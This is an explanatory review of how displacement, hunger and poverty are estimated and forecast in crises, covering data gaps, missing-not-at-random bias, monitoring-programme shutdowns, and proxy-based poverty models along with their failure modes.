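Iradukunda and colleagues estimate that about 10 million people were away from their home region in late July and August 2022. Their figures rise and fall much like those from a monthly survey by the International Organization for Migration (IOM) and an earlier study of Facebook users. Their total is about 250,000 higher than the Facebook one. They attribute the difference to outages that left almost no Facebook users in Donetsk and Luhansk on some dates. An outage inflated the estimate in the example town, but these outages would have lowered the Facebook total, presumably because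 a region with no usable count was left out. The IOM survey called randomly chosen phone numbers, so all three sources depend on working phones, and their agreement is weaker evidence than a match with a count on the ground would be.

Estimates of people returning home were much less certain. Iradukunda and colleagues tried two methods. With one, they estimated that returns had fallen from over 2 million to about 500,000, and with the other, that returns had risen. They chose the second because a fall seemed unrealistic after Russian troops had left the north. It gave just over 2 million returns in late August, when IOM's estimate was 6 million.

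### Four estimates after Hurricane Maria

Such estimates can differ widely even for the same place, as they do for Puerto Rico. All four sources below recorded a sharp fall in population there after the hurricane.

| Source | Period | Estimated population loss |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau estimates | July 2017 to July 2018 | 130,000 |
| Air passengers | July 2017 to July 2018 | 168,000 |
| One phone company's records | July 2017 to May 2018 | 235,000 |
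| Facebook users | August 2017 to August 2018 | 476,000 |

None of the four sources is reliable enough to check the others against. The census figure relies on surveys that stopped during the worst months. Flight records don't show whether a departing passenger is an emigrant or an aid worker. The phone data omit the first four weeks after the storm, when the network was too damaged for reliable figures, and include only customers who were active on at least ten days in every month. The Facebook group was fixed before the storm, so it could lose members but not gain new arrivals.

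In the first full week after the storm, about half of the Facebook group had no recorded location, and the share was larger in rural areas. The analysts assumed that these people were at home. In the example town, that assumption gives the right answer of 10,000, but it would be badly wrong if the people without locations had fled. The missing locations still roughly showed where the damage was, since the places with the most of them included some of the first that the authorities declared disaster zones.

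### Wealth models in displaced populations

Agencies also need to know how displaced people live, and national surveys rarely include them. *Transfer Learning for Socioeconomic Estimation in Forced-Displacement Settings* (Ndung'u, Daoud and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model of the general population's wealth also works for refugees and other displaced people. The model estimates wealth from satellite images and night lights, and was trained on surveys of about 1.2 million households in 36 African countries between 1990 and 2020.

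The test covered areas of South Sudan, Cameroon and Zambia where displaced people and their hosts live. UNHCR surveys from 2023 to 2025 supplied the labels, a score from 0 to 100 for housing, services, food and, in most of the surveys, possessions. Ndung'u and colleagues averaged the scores over 608 squares, each 6.72 km wide. They first applied the model unchanged, then retrained part of it on some regions and tested it on others.

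The main measure was R², the share of the variation between squares that the model explains. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than giving every square the average score, and a negative value is worse than that. Correlation measures whether higher predictions go with higher scores, even if the predictions are on the wrong scale.

| Country | R² before | R² after | Correlation before | Correlation after |
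|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Sudan | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| Cameroon | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Zambia | −0.49 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.72 |

The unchanged model failed without visible errors, because its predictions clustered near the average of its original training data and each one looked like an ordinary score for an African community. Part of the failure came from a difference in scale, since the old and new surveys define their wealth scores differently. Correlations are not affected by scale, and they improved much less in Cameroon than in the other two countries.

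The two models' results are not fully comparable. The adapted model also received data on buildings that the original lacked, so some of the gain may come from the extra input. In South Sudan, the published errors imply that the variance of scores was about five times as high in the first test as in the second, so the two tests apparently used different sets of squares.

In squares that include part of a camp, the adapted model reached an R² of 0.66, compared with 0.41 elsewhere. But most camps are much smaller than a square, so these scores mix refugees with their neighbours. The model also rated the poorest places too high and the better-off ones too low, so an agency that used a fixed cut-off to choose areas for aid could miss some of those in greatest need.

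When Ndung'u and colleagues then ran the adapted model on later images of South Sudan, its average score fell by 27% between 2023 and 2025, which they consider consistent with the effects of the war in neighbouring Sudan. But no later survey has covered the same places, so the fall is unconfirmed. The calculation also assumes that a given landscape still indicates the same level of wealth after two years of new arrivals. They recommend using the results to decide where to send a survey team, which seems about right.

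### Forecasting displacement

Forecasting is also difficult because the numbers that matter most are sudden jumps. In *Predictive modeling of movements of refugees and internally displaced people*, Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz (2022) forecast monthly arrivals in Somalia's 18 regions using data on conflict, food prices, rainfall, river levels and past arrivals. They trained their models on data up to December 2018 and tested them on data from January 2019 to August 2020.

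The table gives the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error, so a few large errors dominate it. The typical region received 3,255 people a month in the scored data, and the highest figure was 76,267.

| Forecast | Error, 1 month ahead | Error, 3 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network (perceptron) | 6,288 | 6,669 |
| Ridge regression | 6,389 | 7,015 |
| Average of all past months | 6,437 | 6,512 |
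| Same month a year earlier | 8,487 | 8,537 |
| Last month's value | 8,594 | not tested |

The average of all past months nearly matched the best machine-learning model one month ahead and beat every model three months ahead. The persistence baseline, which repeats last month's value, did worst one month ahead. Arrivals in Somalia come in bursts, and for each burst this baseline makes two large errors: it misses the jump, then predicts another that doesn't come. A study that compared its model only with persistence could have reported a large improvement over a very weak baseline.

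Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz still favour machine learning, because an average of the past can never predict an unusual event. They are right about averages, but their own models mostly underestimated the jumps too. The exception was a larger neural network that had largely memorised the training data. Its error was 1,377 on that data and 6,555 on new months.

The data probably made the task look easier than it is. A month with no recorded arrivals could mean that nobody came or that fighting had kept the observers away, so Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz treated such months as missing and dropped them. This removed 53% of the record in one region, Sanaag. The scores therefore come from places and periods with fairly steady reporting, which are unlikely to be the worst ones.

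Later projects have more data and cover more countries, but simple baselines remain strong. UNHCR (2025) aimed to predict displacement six months ahead in each square of a map, using six categories from zero to more than 500 people. Assuming no change was already right 74% of the time. The project excluded the 4,436 of 6,221 squares that had no past displacement, so it could not warn of a crisis in a new place. UNHCR's *Modelling gridded forced displacement across Africa* (2026) describes a deep-learning model for 25 countries that forecasts departures in squares of half a degree, roughly 55 km across. The model is trained on UNHCR's registration records, which omit people who never register.

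Migration Data Portal's *Foresight* describes a model that predicts national displacement up to three years ahead in 26 countries and is often more accurate than the figures humanitarian planners use. This comparison is practical because planners would otherwise rely on those figures, but it does not show that the model beats a simple average.

National totals also change more slowly than monthly arrivals in one region. *Bayesian Projection of Refugee and Asylum Seeker Populations* (Susmann and Raftery, 2024) assumes that each refugee population grows, peaks and then declines, and reports good performance up to ten years ahead. Such a model can project a crisis that has already begun, but it is not designed to predict where the next one will start.

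*Distributional Forecasting of EU Asylum Applications with Dynamic Multivariate Count Models* (2026) found that the best model depended on the country, the time horizon and the measure of error. Forecasting all 27 countries together often helped, because people who don't go to one country may go to another. These models assign probabilities to a range of outcomes, and the probabilities were well calibrated, particularly for unusually high numbers of applications. A government deciding how many spare beds to keep needs the probabilities of those high numbers more than a single best guess.

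### The random-shift model

Switzerland, the Netherlands and the United States have also used algorithms to suggest where to place newly arrived refugees, based on each person's predicted chance of finding work in each region. These algorithms can learn about two-year employment only from people who arrived at least two years ago, and the labour market has changed since then. *Learning under random distributional shifts* (Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler, 2023) models that change as the sum of many small, unpredictable causes.

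In their model, the probability of each outcome for a given kind of person moves by a random amount each year. This movement has variance κ·p(1 − p), where p is the outcome's current probability and κ is a strength between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.01, a 50% chance typically moves by about 5 percentage points and a 1% chance by about 1 point.

Bansak and colleagues compare three strategies. The standard one learns two-year employment from the older arrivals, whose data are complete but out of date. A second uses last year's arrivals but predicts only their first-year employment, a proxy for the real goal. The hybrid learns from the older group how first-year work relates to two-year work, uses this to estimate two-year results for last year's arrivals, and trains on those estimates. Leaving out very small terms, the expected squared errors of the first and third are

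standard: κ₁ · V(X) + κ₂ · V(X)

hybrid: κ₁ · V(X, Y₁) + κ₂ · V(X)

Here κ₁ is the strength of the shift between the older group and last year's, and κ₂ is the strength of the shift between last year's group and today's. X is a person's background and Y₁ is first-year employment. V is the variation in two-year employment that the information in brackets leaves unexplained. Knowing Y₁ as well as X leaves less unexplained, so the first shift affects the hybrid less. Neither strategy can reduce the effect of the second shift, because the newest arrivals have no employment results yet.

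On Dutch asylum data, the hybrid's squared error was 25% lower than the standard strategy's and 20% lower than the proxy's. Nobody can observe how one person would have fared in all 35 regions, so Bansak and colleagues estimated the correct answers with another model trained on all the data, including later results.

The result depends on some strong assumptions. The mix of people may change freely, but the range of possible inputs has to stay the same, so the theory does not cover refugees from a country that the data have never included. The shifts must also average zero, and last year's shift must not help predict the direction of this year's. The theory allows trends that the inputs capture, such as a steady change over calendar time. But a war that closes more businesses every month would violate this assumption if nothing in the inputs reflected it.

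After a temporary shock, such as a pandemic that disrupts the labour market for one year before it recovers, older data may be a better guide than last year's, and the standard strategy can beat the hybrid. Bansak and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough shock could make all historical data useless. The model is therefore much better suited to ordinary economic change in the host country than to the crisis that displaced the refugees.

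## Access: when the worst-hit places stop reporting

People trapped near the fighting may not appear in any records, whereas a refugee who reaches the Netherlands at least appears in Dutch ones. In late November 2026, the Houthi-controlled parts of Yemen had no recent hunger assessment, according to AP's *UN Warns Hunger Will Deepen In The Middle East* (2026), and aid groups were finding those areas harder to reach as the war intensified. Analysts could still assess the government-held areas, where the number of people facing emergency levels of hunger had risen from 1.6 million to 1.8 million.

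Market data tend to stop at the same time. According to PreventionWeb, a UN site on disaster risk, government records such as local food prices often stop during conflict, a well-known cause of food crises.

### Missing not at random

Data are missing not at random when their absence depends on what one wants to measure. Suppose half the people in a region are reachable and 30% of them are in need, while the other half are unreachable and 60% of them are in need. The true rate is 45%, but a survey of the reachable half gives 30%.

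Write u for the unreachable share of the population, R for the rate of need among reachable people and U for the rate among unreachable ones. The survey estimates R, and the truth is (1 − u) · R + u · U, so

bias = R − [(1 − u) · R + u · U] = −u · (U − R)

In the example this is −0.5 × (60% − 30%), which makes the estimate 15 percentage points too low.

Interviewing more reachable people reduces the random error but not the bias, which is larger. With 100 interviews, the typical error from bias and chance together is 15.7 points, and with 10,000 it is 15.0. A random sample of 11 people from the whole region would be equally accurate. The larger survey may even do more harm, because its margin of error would be under one point and an official would have little reason to doubt it.

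Losing access can also make need appear to fall when it is rising. If everyone had been reachable the year before and 40% had been in need, the survey would show need falling by 10 percentage points when it had risen by 5.

Sometimes an agency can correct the bias with information it already has. Suppose 70% of herders and 20% of townspeople are in need, wherever they live. If herders make up 20% of the reachable half and 80% of the unreachable half, the rates of need are again 30% and 60%. An agency that knows from a census that half the region's people are herders can weight its interviews accordingly and get the correct regional rate, 45%. Statisticians confusingly call data "missing at random" when their absence depends only on things the agency has recorded.

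In that case, the difference between the two halves is covariate shift. But if a siege has left herders in the closed half hungrier than herders elsewhere, the difference includes concept shift, and the weighted estimate is still too low. Interviews in the reachable half can't establish which is true. Without further assumptions, they only narrow the regional rate to between 15% and 65%, the same kind of range as the one for silent phones.

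### What pipelines do with gaps

Most models need a value for every input, so the software that prepares the data (the pipeline) has to handle any gaps. The table applies four common ways of doing this to the example. It assumes that the last survey of the closed half before access ended found 35% of people in need. It also assumes that areas without reports in the training data were mostly quiet places where 20% were in need.

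| Treatment of the gap | Estimate for closed half | Estimate for region |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the area | none | 30% |
| Carry the last value forward | 35% | 32.5% |
| Borrow from neighbours | 30% | 30% |
| Treat absence as a signal | 20% | 25% |
| Truth | 60% | 45% |

Missing data has already distorted a major global hunger figure. The Global Report on Food Crises counted 296 million people in acute food insecurity in 53 countries in 2024 and 266 million in 47 countries in 2025, according to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2026). The share of the analysed population in need rose slightly, from 22.3% to 22.9%. WFP's *Acute food insecurity and malnutrition remain alarmingly high as crises deepen* (2026) attributes most of the apparent decline to missing data. Burkina Faso, the Republic of Congo and Ethiopia lacked comparable data for 2025. They had accounted for more than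 27 million people the year before, almost as many as the total fall of 30 million.

Developers also drop incomplete records when they train and test models, which can make crises look rarer or more common than they were. In Machefer and colleagues' hunger data, a typical test period with IPC/CH labels had 21% of records in crisis when they kept only complete records, and 43% when they allowed some gaps. With FEWS NET labels, the share was 28% with only complete records and 21% with some gaps allowed.

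Carrying the last value forward works well while conditions are stable. In Yemen, the last nationwide projection ran to February 2026 and put 18.3 million people in crisis or worse. Fighting resumed in July, so anyone still using that figure in November was relying on an estimate from before the escalation. Model inputs can become outdated in the same way. Machefer and colleagues repeat the last known food price when a series ends. Their model's crisis signal rises sharply once prices are more than 1.5 standard deviations above the seasonal norm. If a market stops reporting before prices reach that level, the filled-in series will never reach it.

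How well a district's missing data can be estimated from other places depends on which places are used. For districts without their own prices, Machefer and colleagues use a national average, which can only come from markets that report. According to The Independent, FEWS NET's analysts sometimes make a more careful comparison, matching a part of a conflict that has little data with a better-documented part. A besieged town that still has data is probably a better guide to another besieged town than the quiet district next door, but someone has to know enough about both towns to match them.

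The fourth practice lets the model learn from missing data. Many models consist of decision trees, which sort records using a series of tests, such as whether the food price is above a certain level. For each test, training can also send records with no price down whichever branch gives fewer mistakes on past data. If past gaps came mostly from quiet countries that nobody monitored closely, a missing price will lower the predicted risk. When a siege then closes the market, a missing price goes with a much higher risk, which is concept shift. If past gaps came mostly from war zones, the model would overestimate the risk in a country whose statistics office had merely lost its funding.

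Some pipelines replace missing values with zero, as Machefer and colleagues do for conflict events and annual displacement figures. This makes sense if the database has full coverage, but a district with no one left to report the fighting also gets a zero. The Independent gives an example from satellite monitoring, in which a region's herds appeared to have died because the satellite passed over only at midday, when the animals were sheltering under trees.

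Utkar reports such errors in several complex emergencies. The places with the weakest data were also among the most vulnerable, and their risk indicators were sometimes lower than conditions on the ground suggested. Displacement reports were late or incomplete, and market prices arrived irregularly. Analysts then learned to mark these regions for closer review instead of treating them as low priority. Utkar gives no figures for the size of the errors, and only people who knew the conditions on the ground could notice them.

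### How WFP estimates hunger without a survey

WFP plans operations in countries with and without good data, so it cannot drop those without. For its global total, it uses a country's IPC/CH assessment if there is one, then falls back on its own assessments, the UN's humanitarian response plans and FEWS NET, in that order (*Estimating the number of people in acute food insecurity*, 2025). It takes each country's peak figure for the year, or the previous year's peak if the current one is unavailable.

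WFP's total for 2025 was 318 million people in 68 countries, compared with 266 million in 47 countries in the Global Report. WFP says the two totals differ in method as well as coverage. About two-thirds of WFP's figure came from IPC/CH assessments. WFP left out nine countries that still had no usable data, including North Korea and Libya.

When displaced people have not been assessed, one figure WFP uses instead is the number of people it already assists. That number can fall because WFP has lost money or access, even while hunger is rising.

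WFP has also used machine learning to fill gaps on its hunger map. WFP's *About HungerMapLIVE* describes a version covering 94 countries, in which a model estimated food consumption for provinces without daily survey data. According to a WFP presentation, the target indicators were a score for the amount and variety of food households eat and an index of how often they resort to measures such as skipping meals. The inputs included rainfall, vegetation, night lights, market prices and conflict, and the initial data covered 63 countries over 14 years.

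This is a more sophisticated way of borrowing from neighbours. The model learns how hunger relates to rainfall, prices and conflict in places WFP could survey, then applies this to places it could not. The estimates can be good if the two kinds of place differ only in the model's inputs, but they will be too low if being cut off makes people hungrier in ways those inputs don't capture. The model also measures conflict by reported deaths, so it may miss killings in the places that are hardest to reach.

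In April 2026, WFP released a platform that covers more than 50 countries and includes predictive modelling supported by Google, according to UN Geneva's *New food alert platform helps humanitarians combat hunger* (2026). WFP said at the launch that its "data footprint" had shrunk by 25% in a year. With fewer surveys, a model has to estimate conditions in more places and has less new data to learn from.

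### Forecasting food crises from incomplete data

Machefer and colleagues built their November 2026 study around this problem. Their dataset has 83 inputs for 80 countries, by month and district, from 2007 to 2024, but the labels cover far less. FEWS NET phases exist for 28 countries and are missing from 81% of records, while IPC/CH phases exist for 49 countries and are missing from 87%.

Both leading models can accept missing inputs. HistXGBoost combines many decision trees, and TabPFN is a neural network that its developers trained in advance on artificial data tables. For each successive four-month period, Machefer and colleagues trained the models on earlier data and tested how well they predicted whether each district would be in crisis or worse.

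Accuracy and the F1 score depend only on the yes-or-no forecast, so they are fairer to the persistence baseline than the Brier score is. The table gives results for forecasts three months ahead. The F1 scores are for districts whose status had varied over time.

| Forecast | Accuracy, IPC/CH | Accuracy, FEWS NET | F1, IPC/CH | F1, FEWS NET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 87% | 90% | 0.79 | 0.72 |
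| HistXGBoost | 85% | 87% | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Persistence | 84% | 90% | 0.74 | 0.74 |

With IPC/CH labels, the models did slightly better than persistence, which assumes that nothing will change. With FEWS NET labels, persistence did as well or a little better. None of these differences is larger than the usual variation between test periods, so the models add little as yes-or-no alarms. Their probabilities are more useful, because an agency that can help only 20 of 50 threatened districts needs a ranking, and persistence does not provide one.

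The models also have to work when the previous assessment is unavailable. Removing it from the inputs lowered the F1 score by up to 20 percentage points when the data included only complete records. In the fuller dataset, which allows some gaps, no measure fell by more than 7 points. Machefer and colleagues conclude that the other inputs carry enough information to forecast without it. That is encouraging for a country whose assessment is late, though a loss of 7 points would be larger than any lead over persistence in the table. (Persistence would suffer too, since it would have to rely on an older assessment.)

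Scores for individual countries need careful reading because they depend partly on how common crises are in each country. The main measure here, the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), measures how well a model ranks crises above non-crises. A model that ranks districts at random gets a PR-AUC equal to the share of cases in crisis. The rank correlation between a country's PR-AUC and its share of crises was above 0.92 with IPC/CH labels and 0.56 with FEWS NET labels.

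The clearest case is Afghanistan, where the PR-AUC was 0.963 with IPC/CH labels and 0.404 with FEWS NET labels. Crises made up 90.7% of cases under IPC/CH and 29.3% under FEWS NET, so random ranking would have scored 0.907 and 0.293. The difference in crisis rates alone would therefore produce a gap about this large. The IPC/CH record for Afghanistan starts only in 2017, and crises have been frequent since then.

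More data did not solve the problem. Nigeria contributed over 11,000 test cases with IPC/CH labels, yet its PR-AUC was 0.429. Scores were nearly perfect in Yemen and South Sudan, where agencies hardly need a model to identify a food crisis, but weak in countries where crises are rare and a warning would be most informative.

### Gaps caused by a new crisis

A model that handles the gaps in past data may not handle those that a new war creates. Many gaps in the dataset exist only because a monitoring programme had not yet reached a country. WFP's food-consumption data, for example, start in October 2018 and cover 33 countries, and monthly displacement counts start in 2019.

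Before the model receives the data, the pipeline also fills gaps in some of the series that war is most likely to interrupt. If prices stop, the model gets the last known price, and if reports of fighting stop, it may get a zero, so its ability to handle missing values goes unused. For a gap in the middle of a price series, Machefer and colleagues draw a straight line between the prices on either side, which uses a later price that a forecaster at the time would not have had. They acknowledge this and expect the effect to be minor because the gaps are short. This method can't be used when a market has closed indefinitely, because there is no later price.

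The fuller dataset includes a record only if at most 20% of its inputs are missing. Local food prices and WFP's household indicators make up 22 of the 83 inputs, or 27%. If the limit applies to all 83 inputs, a district missing both would not have been in the test.

The most serious limitation is that testing a prediction requires a label to compare it with. If access to a district closes so completely that nobody can assess it, the district drops out of the test data too, and the published score covers only the places that analysts could still assess. The bias from the example therefore also affects the measurement of the model's accuracy.

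A better test would take a past conflict, hide all local inputs for the affected districts from the month the fighting began onward, and compare the forecasts with assessments made after access returned. The study removed only the previous assessment, which is a much milder test, so it is fairly good evidence that such models can cope with a late assessment but weak evidence about how they would perform for a district under siege.

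### When monitoring programmes close

Data can also disappear because a government stops paying for them. On 27 January 2025 the contractor that runs FEWS NET received a stop-work order from the US government, and the website went offline two days later, according to Eco-Business' *Global hunger monitor faces ‘large gap’ after US aid cuts*. It came back in late June. Reuters' *US famine monitor to halt reporting as funding shortfall hits staff* (2026) says the suspension lasted five months, which fits the dates better than the six months reported in NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026).

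The website's return did not restore the data missing from the pause. FEWS NET (2025) said at the relaunch that its teams would work to fill the gaps in data collection, and its data download service returned only in August, according to FEWS NET's *Data Explorer Knowledge Base* (2025). The pause affected at least one model, the World Bank's global estimate of severe food insecurity, which normally uses three FEWS NET assessment cycles a year but used only one for its preliminary 2025 estimate.

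Switching to the other set of labels would have only partly solved the problem. Devex's *As famine data dries up, can AI step in?* reports that the shutdown also crippled data gathering for the IPC. According to the World Bank, only two of the 18 countries in the March 2026 Cadre Harmonisé round had newly collected data to support it. A model can still train on such assessments, but the labels rest on less evidence than before.

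The 2025 shutdown affected every country that FEWS NET covered, so it mainly made the data older and scarcer. In 2026, the US State Department ordered FEWS NET to stop publishing reports on just three countries, Somalia, Yemen and Afghanistan, all of which had widespread hunger. It lifted the order in September. The order was political, but averaging hunger over the remaining countries would still have given too low a figure, as it would have if fighting had cut off access.

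The latest interruption is again general. Reuters reported in November 2026 that FEWS NET would not publish its December update and that more than half its field workers would lose their jobs by the end of the year. The State Department said it did not intend to close the network and that the network's work had funding through April 2027.

The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), a programme of household surveys in low- and middle-income countries, lost its US funding in February 2025. This halted more than two dozen surveys in progress, Jerving reports in *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* (2026). For a time, new researchers could not apply for the existing data either, according to King's *Demographic and Health Survey (DHS) Data Again Available to New Users*. A three-year grant from the Gates Foundation in July 2025 stabilised the programme. By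 May 2026 it had 15 surveys under way, according to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026), though on a narrower basis than before, and the grant ends in 2028.

Losing these surveys affects models more slowly than losing a hunger assessment, because a household survey stays useful for several years. But PRB reports that the DHS supplied 57% of the child mortality data and 24% of the fertility data for the least developed countries in the UN's 2024 population estimates. In some countries it supplied 80% to 90% of all input data. The UN can still publish a population estimate for these countries without a new survey, but more of it will be projection, and models that use it as an input will receive it in the usual format.

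Budget cuts have also put "tremendous pressure" on early warning systems to save money with machine learning, according to Weston Anderson, lead author of a 2026 commentary in *Nature Food*. In the University of Maryland's *AI Can Help Predict Food Crises, but Experts Advise Caution*, Anderson and colleagues warn that such models can struggle where data are poor and can miss new threats. An agency that replaces its surveys with a model saves money at first but loses the labels it needs to check whether the model still works.

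## Proxies that do not move when living conditions worsen

A model can miss a crisis even when its data are complete and correct. Suppose a bricklayer loses his job in a lockdown and his family cuts back to one meal a day. They have the same house, radio and schooling as before. An interviewer repeating the poverty scorecard would correctly record the same answers as last year, so the family's score would not change. This is the same concept shift as the lockdown in the roof example.

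The same problem affects national poverty estimates. A full consumption interview can take one to two hours per household, so between full surveys statisticians often use a shortcut called survey-to-survey imputation. They fit a model to the last full survey, ask a new sample of households 10 to 20 short questions, often by phone, and use the model to turn the answers into a poverty rate:

estimated rate = Σ Q(x) · P(poor | x)

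Here Q(x) is the share of households that now give the set of answers x, and P(poor | x) is the share of households with those answers that were poor in the last full survey. If Q(x) is the same as before for every set of answers, the sum equals the old poverty rate, however incomes have changed.

In *How survey-to-survey imputation can fail*, Newhouse, Shivakumaran and colleagues examined a case from Sri Lanka where the method gave the wrong poverty trend between 2006 and 2009. They point out that the method works only if both surveys ask their questions in the same way and the shared questions explain a large share of the change in household spending over time. Roof material, for example, can explain much of the difference in spending between two households in the same year but none of the change from one year to the next.

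### The argument for fast-changing proxies

One proposed remedy is a more flexible algorithm, and another is a different set of questions. Yoshida, Kawashima and Takamatsu (2026), in *Survey-to-Survey Poverty Monitoring under Economic Shocks*, argue for different questions. Their argument has five steps:

1. A model's estimate can change only if its inputs change.
2. The usual inputs, such as housing, possessions, education and household size, change slowly, while a shock can cut consumption sharply.
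3. After a shock, households with the same answers as before are therefore more often poor. Any model fitted earlier still applies the old rate, whether it is a linear regression or a neural network.
4. Some other answers change almost as fast as living conditions do, for example whether the household ate meat or sugar in the past week, or how it rates its own economic situation.
5. If households with the same slow and fast answers are as likely to be poor after the shock as before it, a model that uses both kinds of answer gives the right poverty rate.

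The last step turns a concept shift into a covariate shift. In the earlier example, 50 of the 500 metal-roofed households were poor before the lockdown and 300 were poor after it. Suppose that 75 of the 500 had eaten no meat in the week before the first survey, and that these 75 included all 50 poor households. After the lockdown, 450 households go without meat. A model that uses only roofs still estimates 50 poor households. A model that also uses meat consumption applies the old poverty rate of two-thirds to the 450 and correctly estimates 300.

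The condition is stricter for a poverty rate than for average consumption, because the whole distribution of consumption among households with the same answers has to stay the same. Suppose consumption among these households is normally distributed, with an average of $3 a day and a standard deviation of $1. If the poverty line is $2, 16% of them are poor. If a shock leaves the average at $3 but raises the standard deviation to $2, 31% are poor. A model trained before the shock could then estimate average consumption correctly but miss about half of the poor households.

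### Tests in simulated and real shocks

Yoshida and colleagues first simulated 10,000 households whose consumption depended partly on a slow characteristic and partly on a component hidden from the model. The simulated shock worsened only the hidden component. Without a fast proxy, the model estimated a poverty rate of 46% when the true rate was 84%. Adding one fast proxy removed almost all the error. The simulation illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence about real crises, because they built the proxy to follow the hidden component.

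The tests on real surveys are more informative. For each country, Yoshida and colleagues trained four kinds of model (linear regression, random forests, gradient boosting and deep learning) on one round of data and applied them to a later round in which the true poverty rate was known.

| Country | True rate before | True rate after | Estimates without fast proxies | Linear regression with fast proxies |
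|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda (2019/20 lockdowns) | 18.5% | 21.9% | a fall in poverty | 21.2% |
| Afghanistan (2011/12 to 2016/17) | 38.3% | 54.5% | 34% to 43% | 53.3% |

In Afghanistan, even the best algorithm without fast proxies gave an estimate more than 11 percentage points too low, while plain regression with fast proxies came within about one point. In a World Bank summary, the same three economists report that linear models with fast proxies did as well as more complex methods, and sometimes better.

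The third country, Rwanda, was growing between 2005/06 and 2010/11, and all four models did well there without fast proxies. The slow inputs had improved along with consumption. This asymmetry between growth and decline probably arises because a family that buys a metal roof when it becomes richer rarely goes back to thatch when it becomes poorer.

In a review of the same title for the World Bank, Iska and Tariq (2026) reran the code on the restricted survey data and reproduced every result. This largely rules out reporting errors, but it does not show how often the method would work elsewhere. The three countries are illustrations from a larger body of evidence, which the World Bank plans to extend to more than 50 countries and 100 episodes. The economists also had the true rates for comparison, but an agency has to choose its proxies during a crisis without them.

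### When the fast proxy fails too

A fast proxy can fail for reasons unrelated to income. Suppose fighting closes the road to the town's only meat market. Rich and poor households stop eating meat, 450 of the 500 metal-roofed households report eating none, and the model estimates that 300 are poor when the true number is still 50. The model can also underestimate poverty. If wages collapse but an aid agency hands out tinned meat, perhaps only 75 households go without, and the model estimates that 50 are poor when the true number is 300.

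Yoshida and colleagues tested a milder version of this problem. The World Bank's *Reproducibility Package for "Survey-to-Survey Poverty Monitoring under Economic Shocks"* describes a simulation in which the coefficient linking the proxy to the hidden component rises from 1.5 to 2.0 during the shock. A model that has learned the old coefficient captures three-quarters of the average change in living standards, so the proxy still helps but the estimate is biased. Another simulation compares milk and eggs as proxies during a conflict. The link between milk and the hidden effect of the conflict stays stable, while the link for eggs changes. In a real survey, nobody would know in advance which food's link would stay stable.

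Some proxies can mislead from the start. People buy less of certain cheap staples as they get richer, so eating more of them can be a sign of hardship. The World Bank advises analysts to check that a proxy moves with other consumption items and wider economic trends, and to compare the final estimate with GDP growth and food security. These checks are sensible, but they work better in a recession than in a siege, where markets, price collection and hunger assessments may all have stopped.

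Yoshida and colleagues accept that any model trained before a shock fails if the relation between its inputs and welfare changes. Their remedy relies on the fairly plausible assumption that a lockdown leaves poverty unchanged among people with the same type of roof, the same diet and the same view of their own finances. It is much harder to believe this of people who are matched only by type of roof. The assumption is weakest in famines and blockades, which disrupt food supplies directly, and only new consumption data can test it.

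### Choosing a model before the shock

An agency usually has to choose among several candidate models. The World Bank tested how well people make this choice in a contest that ran from November 2025 to February 2026. The World Bank's *Poverty Prediction Challenge* (2026) reports 1,322 registrations and more than 500 valid solutions. Participants trained their models on three surveys with consumption data and predicted consumption in three newer surveys where the organisers had withheld it.

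The World Bank's *Best within years, wrong across years* describes a poverty-prediction competition in which participants could see their scores only on data from 2015 to 2018, while the final ranking used data from 2022, after COVID-19. Models that relied on standard inputs such as education, housing and employment often predicted that poverty had fallen when it had risen. Employment can change faster than housing, but a model that uses it will still miss a fall in living standards if people keep their jobs while prices rise much faster than wages.

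Nearly half the participants did not choose the best of their own models for the final ranking. Of those whose best model would have put them in the top ten, only one finished there. The early scores helped identify weak models, but small differences between good ones often disappeared or reversed on the 2022 data. Teams in the BRIGHT Challenge had the same problem with damage maps.

The contest was harder than real work in one respect, because the organisers did not name the country and participants could not use what they knew about its economy. An analyst who knew that real wages had collapsed would have had good reason to distrust a model that showed poverty falling. The World Bank recommends using such knowledge and checking how much estimates vary between reasonable models. However, agreement between models is only weak evidence that they are right here, since models that share the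 same slow-changing inputs tend to be wrong in the same direction.

### How poverty scores age

Poverty scores based on household characteristics, known as proxy means tests, also become less accurate in ordinary years. *Moving targets* (Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, 2023) measured this decline using ten years of national surveys from four African countries. The average rate of wrongly including or excluding households was 42.4% with fresh data and rose by 1.7 percentage points for each year without an update. Programmes typically update only every five to eight years, and after eight years the error rate would be about 56%. A six-country version of the study found a similar loss of accuracy of 1.5 to 1.9 points a year.

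Aiken and colleagues divide the decline into two parts. In "model decay", the relation between characteristics and poverty changes. In "data decay", the programme's records of those characteristics go out of date, for example because a household has had another child or built another room. Data decay contributed about three times as much as model decay, so asking households the same questions again would remove most of the decline. New interviews would not help with the bricklayer's family, whose answers are up to date. Aiken and colleagues recommend updating both the records and the formula every one to three years, which suits gradual change but is too slow for a sudden shock.

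Poverty can also change quickly without a national crisis. Hillebrecht, Klonner and Pacere (2020) followed households in the Nouna area of Burkina Faso from 2007 to 2009 in *Dynamic Properties of Poverty Targeting*. Of those in the poorest 30% in 2007, 53% were no longer in that group a year later. A score fixed in 2007 would have been out of date for many families before the first benefits arrived.

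Hillebrecht and colleagues mainly compared a proxy means test using 15 characteristics with selection by the community. In 2007, each village or neighbourhood elected three informants, who sorted cards representing individual households to pick the poorest 30% for discounted health insurance. The researchers worked out which households the test would have picked, then compared both selections with measured consumption.

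In 2007 the test's error rate was 4.7 percentage points lower than the community's. Twelve months later it was 12% higher in relative terms. After 30 months the two methods performed about equally overall, and in the villages neither was much better than picking households at random. The community's lead at 12 months is only borderline significant on its own, but the reversal since 2007 is clear. The test had an advantage in 2007 because the researchers fitted its formula to the same survey they used to judge it.

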